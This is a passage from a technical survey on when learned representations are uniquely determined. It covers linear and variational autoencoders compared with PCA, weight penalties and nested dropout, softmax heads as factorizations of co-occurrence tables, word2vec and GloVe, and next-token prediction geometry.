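If the points are (m, 1) and (m, −1) instead, S has eigenvalues m² and 1. The bias-free network learns the direction (0, 1) when m is between −1 and 1, and (1, 0) when m is outside that range. Its representation therefore depends on where zero lies on the measurement scale. For example, converting a temperature column from Celsius to kelvin can change the directions a bias-free autoencoder learns, even though the principal directions stay the same.

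When m is exactly 1, S is the identity matrix and every direction gives the same loss. PCA still has a unique answer, so removing the biases has made the model less identifiable. Removing them can also make the model more identifiable, as when the data vary equally in all directions around a non-zero mean. PCA then has no preferred direction, but a bias-free network with one latent entry has a unique one, the direction of the mean.

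Only the decoder's bias, c, improves the fit. With c = 0, every reconstruction lies in a subspace through the origin, and W alone can produce the closest point in it, so the encoder's bias, b, can't lower the error. With b = 0 and c free, the network reaches the full optimum. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) extends the result to encoders with any activation function. If the decoder is linear, its best bias is c = x̄ − Mh̄, where h̄ is the mean latent vector. The remaining problem is to predict x − x̄ from h − h̄.

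When both biases are free, the representation can also shift, because the decoder bias c compensates as the bias of a head would. Leaving out the biases removes the shift. This doesn't reduce accuracy on centred data, but on other data the subspace may no longer be the principal one.

In some datasets, leaving out the biases requires just one extra latent entry. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) points out that if the top eigenvector of S is parallel to the mean, the other eigenvectors of S are also eigenvectors of C. If the data also vary little along the mean, a bias-free autoencoder with k + 1 entries covers the first k principal directions as well as the mean. In practice, the top uncentred direction was almost parallel to the mean. *A Bias Trick for Centered Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2019) uses a related observation to approximate the centred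 components. It appends a large constant to every data point, runs an uncentred PCA with k + 1 components and keeps all but the first. Baldi and Hornik had already suggested extending their theorem to networks with biases by adding a unit with a fixed value.

Some analysts skip centring on purpose. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, give the example of text data, where subtracting the mean would create meaningless negative values. The uncentred method is called latent semantic analysis.

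### An equal penalty on all weights

From here on, we assume centred data with distinct variances λ₁ > λ₂ > …, and Λₖ is the diagonal matrix of the first k. The table shows how different restrictions change the optimal encoder when the penalties are small enough to keep all k components.

| Restriction | Optimal encoder W | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| None | TVₖᵀ | Any invertible linear map T |
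| Penalty γ‖MW‖² on the product | T(I + γΛₖ⁻¹)^(−1/2)Vₖᵀ | Any invertible linear map T |
| Penalty γ(‖W‖² + ‖M‖²) | Q(I − γΛₖ⁻¹)^(1/2)Vₖᵀ | A rotation Q |
| Nested dropout | DVₖᵀ, with D diagonal and invertible | The sign and scale of each entry |
| A different penalty γᵢ for each latent entry | D(I − ΓΛₖ⁻¹)^(1/2)Vₖᵀ, with D = diag(±1, …, ±1) | The sign of each entry |

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and Γ is the diagonal matrix of the penalties γᵢ.

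The third row is the L2 penalty, or weight decay, common in deep learning. For the unpenalised solutions, ‖W‖² + ‖M‖² equals ‖T‖² + ‖T⁻¹‖². If T has singular values tᵢ, this is the sum of tᵢ² + 1/tᵢ², which is smallest when every tᵢ is 1, making T a rotation. The penalty therefore rules out stretching but still allows any rotation.

The penalty, whose strength is γ, also shrinks the weights. The autoencoder reconstructs a component with variance λᵢ at 1 − γ/λᵢ of its original size, and drops it if λᵢ is below γ. For example, when γ = 0.2, it reconstructs components with variances 4 and 1 at 0.95 and 0.80 of their original size.

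Kunin and colleagues prove that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every point where the gradient vanishes. Let R = (I − MW)S. The two gradient equations are

γW = MᵀR and γM = RWᵀ.

They first show that R is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Transposing the second equation and subtracting it from the first then gives

(W − Mᵀ)(R + γI) = 0.

Since R + γI is invertible, W = Mᵀ.

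The optimal decoder is therefore M = Vₖ(I − γΛₖ⁻¹)^(1/2)Qᵀ, which has the form of an SVD. The variances are distinct, so the singular values are too, and an SVD of the trained decoder returns the principal directions up to sign. Without the penalty, M = VₖT⁻¹, and its singular vectors depend on the arbitrary matrix T.

This result grew out of *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018), which reported that an SVD of the trained weights recovered the principal directions and gave a theorem to explain it. The theorem surprised Kunin and colleagues, because the unpenalised loss is the same for every T. They read Plaut's code and found that it used an L2 penalty. Plaut retracted the theorem after they wrote to him. His observation was correct, but it was due to the penalty, a training setting that many people would regard as a detail.

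A penalty on the product MW acts on the reconstruction function. It shrinks components by different amounts, so the singular vectors of MW are the principal directions. But MW doesn't change when T does, so the penalty doesn't determine how the function is divided between encoder and decoder. Kunin and colleagues trained all three versions on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with nine latent entries. The singular vectors of the decoder matched the principal directions only with separate penalties on W and M.

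A restriction on the representation itself can also leave a rotation undetermined. Requiring the latent entries to be uncorrelated with variance 1 (whitening) does not select the principal directions, because whitened entries can still be rotated, as in ICA. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states that whitening constraints do select them. Requiring the columns of M to be perpendicular unit vectors isn't enough either, but combining this with uncorrelated entries selects the principal directions, up to order and sign.

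### Unequal penalties and nested dropout

An equal penalty on all latent entries makes the principal directions recoverable, but a rotation may still mix several components in each entry. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) remove this rotation by penalizing the encoder and decoder weights of each entry by a different amount, γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γₖ. They prove that if γₖ is below λₖ, the loss is at its minimum exactly when the first entry tracks the first principal component, the second tracks the second, and so on. Only the signs remain undetermined, and every local minimum is again global.

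To see why, suppose a latent entry with penalty γ represents a component with variance λ. With the best shrinkage, it contributes 2γ − γ²/λ to the loss. The sum of the 2γ terms is the same however components are assigned to entries. The γ²/λ terms lower the loss most when larger penalties go with smaller variances, so the component with the largest variance gets the smallest penalty. Bao and colleagues extend this to partial rotations by rotating two latent entries through an angle and showing that the loss varies as a cosine of that angle.

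The formula also shows that the loss is only slightly lower for the correct assignment. With variances 4 and 1 and penalties 0.1 and 0.2, the correct assignment has a loss of 0.5575 and the swapped one a loss of 0.58. Dropping the second component would raise the loss by 0.64, almost 30 times as much as the swap. Training therefore finds the subspace quickly but approaches the correct rotation slowly, because the loss changes little as the solution rotates.

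Bao and colleagues measure this with the condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the minimum. The larger it is, the more steps gradient descent needs. Even with the best choice of penalties, they show that it is at least

2(k − 1)(λ₁ − λₖ) Σᵢ(λᵢ − λₖ) / (λ₁λₖ), summing over i = 2, …, k − 1.

This is about 580 for ten components with variances 10, 9, …, 1, and about 6,200 for twenty components with variances 20, 19, …, 1.

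Nested dropout, which Rippel and colleagues introduced in 2014, also produces nearly the same representation. Each training step draws a random number j and sets all latent entries after the jth to zero. The first entry must therefore give the best possible reconstruction on its own, the first two must do so together, and so on. PCA satisfies all these conditions at once. For each j, the product of the first j columns of M and the first j rows of W must equal VⱼVⱼᵀ, so the jth column times the jth row must equal vⱼvⱼᵀ. This fixes the direction of each entry but not its scale. Bao and colleagues analysed a version that averages over j exactly and found that its condition number grows at least as fast as k².

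Their experiments agree with the analysis. On MNIST with 20 latent entries, the equal penalty never aligned the entries with the components. Unequal penalties aligned them slowly under gradient descent with momentum, and faster under Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. On artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, both unequal penalties and the averaged nested dropout failed at large k to reach even a loose standard of alignment within 50,000 passes through the data, regardless of the optimiser. This failure is hard to see in the training loss, because the reconstruction error is already low by then.

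Bao and colleagues also propose a faster method that adds a small rotation of the latent entries to each gradient step. The rotation makes the entries less correlated without affecting the reconstruction error, and the modified step isn't the gradient of any loss. Someone who only wants the principal components can more easily get them by training with an equal penalty and computing one small SVD at the end.

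### Equal variances

When two components have equal variances, the autoencoder, like PCA, leaves them free to rotate within the plane they span. Unequal penalties determine which two latent entries represent that plane, but not the directions within it. If λₖ equals λₖ₊₁, even the subspace isn't unique.

Near-ties between variances matter as well as exact ties, as Szwagier and Pennec's thresholds for PCA suggest. Baldi and Hornik did not consider exact ties a serious limitation, since a little noise makes all variances distinct. But when two variances are nearly equal, the difference in loss between the right and the wrong assignment is small, because in the formula above it is proportional to 1/λ₂ − 1/λ₁. The faster method of Bao and colleagues also slows down, because its convergence rate near the solution equals the smallest gap between variances.

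No penalty on the weights can remove a tie in variance that comes from the data's second moments. Kanavati and colleagues' nonlinear version of PCA also looks for statistical independence, as ICA does, and this can determine the rotation among components with equal variance. Their method does not first whiten the data, which would erase the differences in variance that order the other components.

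### What training does without a penalty

An unpenalised loss is the same for every T, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, show that training with stochastic gradient descent is still biased towards some T. This method computes each step from a small random batch of data. At an optimum, the reconstruction error is perpendicular to every column of M. The encoder's gradient depends on the error only through Mᵀ(x − x̂), so it is exactly zero for every batch, but the decoder's gradient is zero only on average. Each batch therefore adds a perpendicular vector to each column of M, which always lengthens the column.

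As a result, the decoder weights grow and the representation shrinks to compensate, while the reconstruction function stays the same apart from small fluctuations. The weights grow faster for components with more variance. The growth stops when the loss surface becomes too steep for the step size η, and the squared scales of all components then approach a common value of about 2/(ηλ₁). A decoder with equal scales in all k directions has perpendicular columns of equal length, so only a rotation would remain undetermined, as with an equal penalty. But the size of the representation would depend on η, which is not part of the model.

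Tying the layers together by requiring M = Wᵀ also leaves only a rotation Q undetermined, because QW and W give the same product WᵀW. This restriction does not reduce accuracy at the optimum, but training may not reach it. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky, 2026) works out how very large tied networks learn from random starting weights. In some of the limits it studies, training slows sharply or remains trapped away from the PCA solution, depending on the starting weights.

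### Linear variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder can align its latent entries without any weight penalty. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analyse the linear case. The decoder is that of probabilistic PCA:

x = Mz + μ + noise, with z ~ N(0, I) and noise ~ N(0, σ²I).

This is factor analysis with the same noise variance for every observed variable. The best μ is the data mean, so μ does the centring that c did before, and fixing it at zero would bring back S in place of C. The best M is

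M = Vₖ(Λₖ − σ²I)^(1/2)R,

where σ² is smaller than λₖ and R is any rotation. The likelihood of the data can't determine R, for the same reason that it couldn't determine the factors in factor analysis.

The VAE's encoder restricts R. Given x, the true distribution of z is Gaussian with covariance σ²(MᵀM + σ²I)⁻¹ = σ²(RᵀΛₖR)⁻¹. The encoder approximates this distribution with a Gaussian whose covariance is diagonal. The training objective penalises any mismatch between the two, and the mismatch can be zero only if RᵀΛₖR is diagonal. If the variances are distinct, R can then only reorder entries or flip their signs, so each column of M is a scaled principal direction at the global optimum. The order of the entries is still not determined, whereas unequal penalties fix it.

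So the restriction that fixes the axes is an assumption about the encoder's noise, which most people make to reduce computation. Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, argue that this assumption has a similar effect in nonlinear VAEs, pushing them locally towards perpendicular directions. Their proof is less general than the linear one because, as Lucas and colleagues note, it relies on linear approximations of the network and a modified objective.

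*The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) gives more direct evidence for the nonlinear case by comparing two kinds of encoder noise on a ring of 96 orientations. With noise of equal size in every direction, the ring was almost round and could have any orientation. With a separate noise level for each latent entry, it became a rounded square with sides parallel to the axes, and 75% of its segments lay within 22.5 degrees of an axis, compared with 50% for a perfect circle. The preference for this alignment was small, however, as separate noise levels lowered the loss by only 0.011.

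### Nonlinear autoencoders

An autoencoder still partly corresponds to PCA if only its encoder is nonlinear. With a linear decoder and k hidden units, all reconstructions still lie in a k-dimensional subspace (shifted, if the decoder has a bias), so the error can't be lower than PCA's. In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, Refinetti and Goldt (2022) tested whether training reaches this bound by simulating a network with three sigmoidal units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, on 1,000-dimensional data with three dominant directions. The error fell in steps, with plateaus at the PCA errors for one, two and three components. At each plateau the network had learned a rotation of the leading components.

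Tying the encoder and decoder weights is harmless in a linear autoencoder, but Refinetti and Goldt found that it makes sigmoidal autoencoders fail. A sigmoidal unit is nearly linear only for small inputs, so the autoencoder can approximate PCA only with small encoder weights and large decoder weights, and tied weights rule out this combination.

Besides centring the data, a bias can make a ReLU unit act almost linearly. Refinetti and Goldt found that ReLU autoencoders need trained biases even on data with mean zero. On symmetric data, a ReLU without a bias outputs zero half the time. A large positive bias keeps wᵀx + b above zero for nearly all inputs, so the unit outputs wᵀx + b, and a decoder bias can subtract the added constant. Removing biases from a ReLU autoencoder can therefore prevent it from computing PCA even on centred data.

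Matching PCA isn't always desirable. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) construct data with two hidden factors that are dependent but uncorrelated. For instance, the second might tend to be large when the first is far from zero in either direction. Only the first factor adds variance along its direction, so the second leaves no trace in the covariance matrix, and a linear autoencoder finds only the first direction. They prove that a nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden unit can pick up both if its activation function suits the dependence. ReLU can work when the second factor is related to the square of the first, and tanh when it is related only to the cube. However, the nonlinear network has a higher reconstruction error than the linear one, so choosing the model with the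 lower error would give the less informative representation.

According to *PCAE* (2026), unequal penalties and nested dropout recover PCA exactly in linear autoencoders but do not extend to autoencoders whose encoder and decoder are both nonlinear, for which the paper proposes a new ordered autoencoder. In an earlier attempt, *PCAAE* (Pham, Ladjal and Newson, 2020) adds latent entries one at a time. It trains the first entry alone, freezes its encoder, trains a second entry with a new decoder, and so on, penalizing correlations between entries.

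Pham and colleagues tested this on images of ellipses that varied in their two axes and their rotation. The first latent entry correlated with the ellipse's area at 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best entry from any VAE they tested. The other two entries tracked the ellipse's elongation in different directions, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.61.

These results are encouraging, but the procedure doesn't make the entries unique. Suppose the second entry, h₂, has mean zero and is independent of the first, h₁. Multiplying h₂ by any positive function of h₁ leaves it uncorrelated with h₁, and a flexible decoder can undo the multiplication because it also receives h₁. The reconstructions and the correlation penalty are therefore unchanged, but the second entry now depends on both of the original ones. A linear encoder can't perform this multiplication, which is why requiring uncorrelated entries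 narrows the possible solutions much more in PCA.

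## Softmax and embedding models as decompositions of a co-occurrence table

A linear autoencoder compresses a table of measurements. Many other networks learn from pairs: an image and its label, a word and a nearby word, or the start of a sentence and the word that comes next. They usually score a pair (x, y) with a dot product h(x)·v(y), where h(x) is the latent representation of x and v(y) is a vector of weights for y. If both vectors have k entries, the table of all the scores is

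L = HVᵀ,

with one row of H for each x and one row of V for each y. Its rank is at most k. Training pushes each score towards some function of how often x and y occur together, so the model factorizes a co-occurrence table that nobody ever writes down. As in a linear autoencoder, the factors are free up to an invertible linear map. Which table the model factorizes depends on the loss and on the bias terms.

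### The canonical dependence matrix

Let P(x, y) be the share of observations in which x and y occur together, and P(x) and P(y) their separate shares. If x and y were independent, P(x, y) would equal P(x)P(y). The canonical dependence matrix measures the departure from independence:

B(x, y) = (P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)) / √(P(x)P(y)).

Correspondence analysis, which statisticians have long used to draw maps of frequency tables, is based on the SVD of this matrix. Let uᵢ and wᵢ be the singular vectors that belong to a non-zero singular value σᵢ. Dividing by the square roots of the frequencies gives a function of x and a function of y,

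fᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x)/√P(x) and gᵢ(y) = wᵢ(y)/√P(y),

each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between them is σᵢ. No function of x and function of y, linear or not, are more strongly correlated than f₁ and g₁, so statisticians call σ₁ the maximal correlation. Each later pair has the highest correlation possible for functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This is CCA without the restriction to linear functions, and it has the same indeterminacy.

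Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon (2019), in *Correspondence Analysis Using Neural Networks*, prove that the factors of correspondence analysis are exactly these functions, and use this to apply the method to data whose table would be too large. For example, an input with n yes-or-no features can need 2ⁿ rows. They train one network on x and another on y to produce matching outputs, and require one network's outputs to be uncorrelated with each other and to have variance 1. This requirement leaves a rotation free, as whitening does in ICA, but an SVD of the small matrix of covariances between the two networks' outputs can remove that freedom.

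### A table with two rows and two columns

Suppose x and y each take two values, with these joint frequencies:

| | y₁ | y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The canonical dependence matrix has rows (0.233, −0.286) and (−0.286, 0.350). Its only non-zero singular value is 0.14/0.24, or about 0.583, and f₁ equals 0.816 at x₁ and −1.225 at x₂.

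If we skip the subtraction, we decompose P(x, y)/√(P(x)P(y)) instead. This matrix has rows (0.833, 0.204) and (0.204, 0.750) and singular values 1 and 0.583. The left and right singular vectors for the value 1 are both (√0.6, √0.4), and dividing their entries by the square roots of the frequencies gives functions that equal 1 everywhere. The extra component therefore reflects only the row and column totals. Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon (2018) note in *Correlated Embeddings of Pairs of Dependent Random Variables* that every table has this trivial component, with a singular value of exactly 1, and that no other singular value can exceed 1.

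A model with one latent entry can keep only one component. If it factorizes the centred matrix, it can reproduce the whole table. If it factorizes the uncentred matrix, it keeps the trivial component, gives x₁ and x₂ the same latent value, and predicts the frequencies 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16 that would hold if x and y were independent. A bias-free autoencoder fails in the same way only when the data mean is far enough from zero, whereas the uncentred factorization fails whenever the remaining singular values are below 1.

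### Softmax training under weak dependence

A classifier with a softmax head turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

P̂(y | x) = exp(h(x)·v(y) + b(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·v(y′) + b(y′)), summing over all labels y′.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P̂(y | x) over the data. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *An Information Theoretic Interpretation to Deep Neural Networks*, show that this loss leads to the canonical dependence matrix when x and y are only weakly dependent. Up to a constant and some smaller terms, it equals

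½‖B − H̃Ṽᵀ‖² + ½ Σ P(y)(μ·ṽ(y) + d̃(y))², summing over y.

Here μ is the mean representation, and ṽ(y) is v(y) minus its mean. The rows of H̃ are √P(x)(h(x) − μ), and the rows of Ṽ are √P(y)ṽ(y). Finally, d̃(y) is the bias minus the label's log frequency, b(y) − log P(y), with its mean subtracted.

The formula comes from two approximations. First, when the dependence is weak, the predictions differ only slightly from the label frequencies. Since eᵗ is close to 1 + t for small t, the predicted ratio P̂(y | x)/P(y) is close to 1 plus a centred score. The true ratio is 1 + B(x, y)/√(P(x)P(y)). Second, cross-entropy penalises small differences between the two ratios approximately by their squares, weighted by P(x)P(y), which gives the first term.

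The best H̃Ṽᵀ is therefore the SVD of B truncated after k components. The theorem gives the singular vectors as optimal factors, but the loss depends only on the product of the factors, so h is determined only up to an invertible linear map and a shift that the bias can offset. Recovering the singular directions from the trained network requires a further restriction or an SVD of the fitted scores.

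The result assumes that the layers below the head can produce any function of x, and that the squared entries of B have a small sum. The second condition excludes most successful classifiers. The sum is 0.34 in the example above, but it is 999 when an image fully determines which of 1,000 labels applies. All 999 non-zero singular values then equal 1, so the SVD of B singles out no directions.

Huang and colleagues tested the theorem on 100,000 samples from a random joint distribution of eight inputs and six labels. The network had one latent entry, and its learned representation, weights and biases closely matched the prediction. The test avoids the main indeterminacy because a single entry can't be rotated or mixed with others.

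They also derived a measure of how much of B a representation captures, the H-score, and computed it for nine networks trained on ImageNet. The raw score predicted accuracy poorly. VGG19 scored 152.7 with an accuracy of 64.7%, while DenseNet201 scored 89.1 with 74.4%. After they subtracted the number of parameters divided by the number of training images, the ranking matched accuracy almost perfectly, so much of the agreement comes from the correction. The H-score also stays the same under any invertible linear map of the representation, so it doesn't measure whether the individual entries match the singular vectors.

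### What the output bias does

The second term of the formula for the loss vanishes when, up to a constant,

b(y) = log P(y) − μ·ṽ(y).

The bias accounts for the label frequencies and compensates for any shift in the representation. Without a bias, μ·ṽ(y) has to reproduce log P(y), so the representation must have a non-zero mean unless the labels are equally frequent.

In the table with two rows, the odds of y₁ against y₂ are 5 to 1 given x₁ and 1 to 3 given x₂, with logarithms 1.609 and −1.099. A softmax head with a bias can produce these odds from a single latent entry with any two distinct values. A head without a bias can also fit them exactly, but only if the latent values are in the ratio 1.609 to −1.099, which leaves only the scale of the representation free.

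However, the representation now depends on how common the labels are. Suppose a researcher collects a new dataset with equal numbers of y₁ and y₂, while the frequencies of x₁ and x₂ within each label stay the same. Both log odds fall by 0.405. With a bias, the old representation still fits if the difference between the two biases changes by 0.405. Without a bias, the latent values must change to the ratio 1.204 to −1.504, even though the inputs carry the same evidence about the labels as before.

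With more labels, removing the bias can also mean that an exact fit needs an extra latent entry. Suppose two equally common inputs, x₁ and x₂, have label probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). With biases, one latent entry fits these exactly, with h equal to 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and weights of 0, 0.203 and −0.203. Without biases, an exact fit needs two entries. The best fit with one entry gives both inputs the same value and predicts (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for each, which matches the overall label frequencies but does not distinguish the inputs.

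Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Dependence Induced Representations*, write the bias as an extra entry of the representation that always equals 1, with b(y) − log P(y) as its weight. This explains the crowding out, because a network without a bias may have to learn the constant entry. They also show that in a suitably regularised model, the dependence between x and y alone determines b(y) − log P(y), but in general not b(y).

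### Strong dependence

Xu and Zheng do not assume weak dependence. They prove that if the cross-entropy loss includes a penalty on the size of h and v, the best representation has the form

h(x) = φ(f₁(x), f₂(x), …),

where the fᵢ are the functions from correspondence analysis and φ depends on the loss. But φ need not be linear, so the representation may no longer be a rescaled or rotated set of singular functions. What the theorem guarantees is that two inputs with the same label probabilities get the same vector. If the input determines the label, all the images in a class share one vector. Researchers have seen trained classifiers approach this state and call it neural collapse.

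This result requires the penalty. An entry that the head ignores, like the ones Sevetlidis appended, makes h larger without improving the fit, so the penalty rules it out. The section on the role of the data and the training task covers a different argument, which gives linear identifiability for softmax models without assuming weak dependence.

### word2vec and GloVe

Word embeddings are vectors that represent words. The popular word2vec method gives each word w a vector h(w) and each neighbouring word c a second vector v(c). Its best-known version learns to tell real pairs of neighbours from random pairs. If a pair occurs n⁺ times among the real pairs and n⁻ times among the random ones, it contributes

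n⁺ log p + n⁻ log(1 − p), with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and z = h(w)·v(c),

to the log-likelihood. This is largest when p = n⁺/(n⁺ + n⁻), or equivalently z = log(n⁺/n⁻). If training draws r random pairs for each real one and picks words in proportion to their frequency, the best dot product is

h(w)·v(c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log r.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which is positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. This result, published by Levy and Goldberg in 2014, assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to give every pair its best score. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) describes its work on language models as a counterpart to Levy and Goldberg's.

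word2vec has no bias terms, but the random pairs do a similar job, because drawing them by frequency divides P(w) and P(c) out of the score. This is exact only if the sampling follows the frequencies. A common variant draws the neighbouring words in proportion to their frequency to the power 3/4, which leaves ¼ log P(c) for the vectors to represent, along with a constant.

GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced in 2014, has explicit biases. It fits the logarithm of the number of times N(w, c) that two words occur near each other, by minimising a weighted sum of

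(h(w)·v(c) + a(w) + b(c) − log N(w, c))².

The biases a(w) and b(c) can account for the log frequencies of the two words, so that the dot product only has to fit the pointwise mutual information. For the two-by-two table, the pointwise mutual information has rows (0.329, −0.875) and (−0.875, 0.629). Both singular values are non-zero, so fitting it exactly with dot products alone requires vectors with two entries. With GloVe's biases, one entry is enough, as it was in correspondence analysis.

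These biases also make the vectors less identifiable, because b(c) can offset a shift of all the word vectors, as the bias of a head can. GloVe's word vectors are therefore determined only up to an affine map. The biases are not uniquely determined either, so we can't assume that a trained bias equals a word's log frequency.

### Equal fit, different scores

Researchers often judge word vectors by how well the cosines of the angles between them match human ratings of word similarity. Rotation and overall rescaling leave these cosines unchanged, but a general linear map can change them while preserving the fit. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the training loss therefore doesn't determine the score. For vectors with d entries, the maps that preserve the fit but can change the cosines form a family with d(d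 + 1)/2 − 1 free parameters, or 45,149 when d is 300.

They measured the effect on published 300-entry vectors, using two standard lists of word pairs with human ratings. The scores are rank correlations with those ratings.

| Vectors and word list | As published | Whitened | Best rescaling found |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| GloVe, WordSim-353 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
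| word2vec, SimLex-999 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |
| GloVe, SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |

Whitening requires the matrix of word vectors to have perpendicular rows of length 1, which picks one member of the equivalence class up to rotation. The last column gives scores after rescaling each of the 300 vector entries separately. Carrington and colleagues chose the scaling factors using the test pairs themselves, so those scores show how much test performance can change without changing the loss, and they would probably be lower on new words.

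In the whitened column, word2vec's lead over GloVe on WordSim-353 falls from the published 0.099 to 0.004, so most of that lead may come from which equivalent solution each method returned. The two sets of vectors were also trained on different texts, so neither gap isolates the effect of the method. The GloVe rows are weaker evidence because GloVe adds each word's two vectors together, and Carrington and colleagues note that the sum is not in general an optimum of the loss.

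Training doesn't seem to pick a member of the equivalence class at random, though. When the GloVe vectors were multiplied by 1,000 random matrices, the original vectors scored near the top of the range of results. This agrees with what Schulte and colleagues found when they rotated latent features at random.

The same freedom explains the common practice of raising the singular values in SVD embeddings to a power and tuning that power for the best score. Every power fits the table equally well, so the tuning searches a one-parameter family within the equivalence class. Carrington and colleagues found that replacing the singular values with arbitrary positive numbers worked about as well in their tests.

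### Fixing some of the vectors

An L2 penalty leaves the embeddings determined only up to a rotation, as it does in a linear autoencoder. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, wanted to remove the rotation too, because they needed to express how uncertain each vector is. With only a penalty, reversing every sign in an embedding gives an equally probable one, so the average over all plausible embeddings is zero for every word.

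They choose k neighbouring words and fix their vectors in advance as the rows of an invertible k × k matrix M. This removes the freedom to transform the embedding, because a linear map that leaves k linearly independent vectors unchanged must be the identity. The restriction doesn't worsen the fit. If the chosen vectors in an embedding are linearly independent, a linear map takes them to M, and applying the inverse transpose of that map to the word vectors preserves every dot product. The uniqueness proof also requires the word vectors to span all k dimensions. If they were all zero, for instance, every choice of the remaining neighbour vectors would give the same scores.

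This makes the parameters identifiable by convention, like setting σ = 1 in the coin example. A different M gives different word vectors, and generally different cosines between them. Yrjänäinen and colleagues first fitted an ordinary penalised embedding and copied k of its vectors into M. They found that the choice of words did not affect their results.

### Language models

A language model applies the softmax setup to text, where x is the text so far (the context) and y is the next token, a word or part of a word. Most context-token pairs never occur, which makes their pointwise mutual information minus infinity. The loss keeps falling as the scores of these pairs become more negative, so the scores do not approach a finite table towards the end of training.

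Zhao and colleagues work out what they approach instead. They make three assumptions: training can choose each context's representation freely, the representation has at least as many entries as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and the model has an equal L2 penalty on H and V that shrinks to zero. The head has no bias. Under these assumptions they prove that the score table splits into two parts,

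L ≈ L₁ + R·L₂, with R growing without limit.

L₁ stays finite and determines the relative probabilities of the tokens that follow a context. L₂ separates those tokens from the ones that never follow it. Of all the tables that separate the two groups by at least 1 and give equal values to the tokens that follow the same context, L₂ has the smallest sum of singular values. As R grows, L₂ dominates, and its SVD determines the directions of the representations, up to a rotation.

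L₂ takes a lot of computation, but a simple table often comes close. The table has a row for each token and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 if it doesn't, minus the column's mean. With a vocabulary of "cat", "dog" and "ran", a context that only "cat" and "dog" can follow has the column (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). The column is the same whether "cat" follows the context 50% or 99% of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove that this centred table equals L₂ in a perfectly symmetric case and give a test for whether it does in other cases. They conjecture that it is a good approximation more generally.

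The centred table measures something different from the canonical dependence matrix. In the two-by-two table, every pair occurs, so all the entries are 1 and centring turns them into zeros, even though x and y are dependent. Centring also removes less than the canonical dependence matrix does. It subtracts a constant from each context's column, which a softmax ignores, but it does not correct for how common each token is. A token that can follow most contexts has high values all along its row, and without an output bias the vectors have to represent this.

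Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, propose that the singular components of this table are the concepts a language model learns. In a toy dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the first component separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals from other animals. They show that, under a simplified squared-error loss, the model learns a component with singular value σ at a time proportional to 1/σ. A small transformer trained with the usual loss also learned broad categories first. It separated plants from animals by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer distinctions, such as which animals live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

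Ties between singular values limit how many of these concepts the data can determine. Zhao and Thrampoulidis consider data in which each context has exactly one next token. If the tokens are equally common, the non-zero singular values are all equal, and any rotation of the components is as good as the original. If half the tokens are R times as common as the rest, there are three distinct non-zero values. With ten tokens and R = 4, these are 2 (four times), 1.58 (once) and 1 (four times). Only the component with the value 1.58 has a determined direction, and it encodes only whether a token is common or rare.

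The tests on real text come in three sizes:

| Model | Data | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| 4-layer transformer with 128 latent entries | 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts from simple children's stories | Cosines between learned vectors, against L₂ and the centred table |
| No network, only the SVD of the centred table | 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts, from children's stories and from Wikipedia | Groups of words with the same signs on the leading components |
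| GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 | 500,000 contexts of 1 to 10 tokens | Groups of words with the same signs on the components of GPT-2's own output weights |

The smallest test, by Zhao and colleagues, is the most direct. It meets the assumption about the number of latent entries, and they trained until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. The cosine heat maps look much like the predicted ones, and contexts with the same set of possible next tokens have almost parallel representations.

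In the other two tests, Zhao and Thrampoulidis examined whether the components are meaningful. Single components were not meaningful, but groups of words that share the same signs on the first five to seven components often were. These groups included past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. However, seven components allow 128 sign patterns, only some of which gave coherent groups, and the researchers judged the groups by eye.

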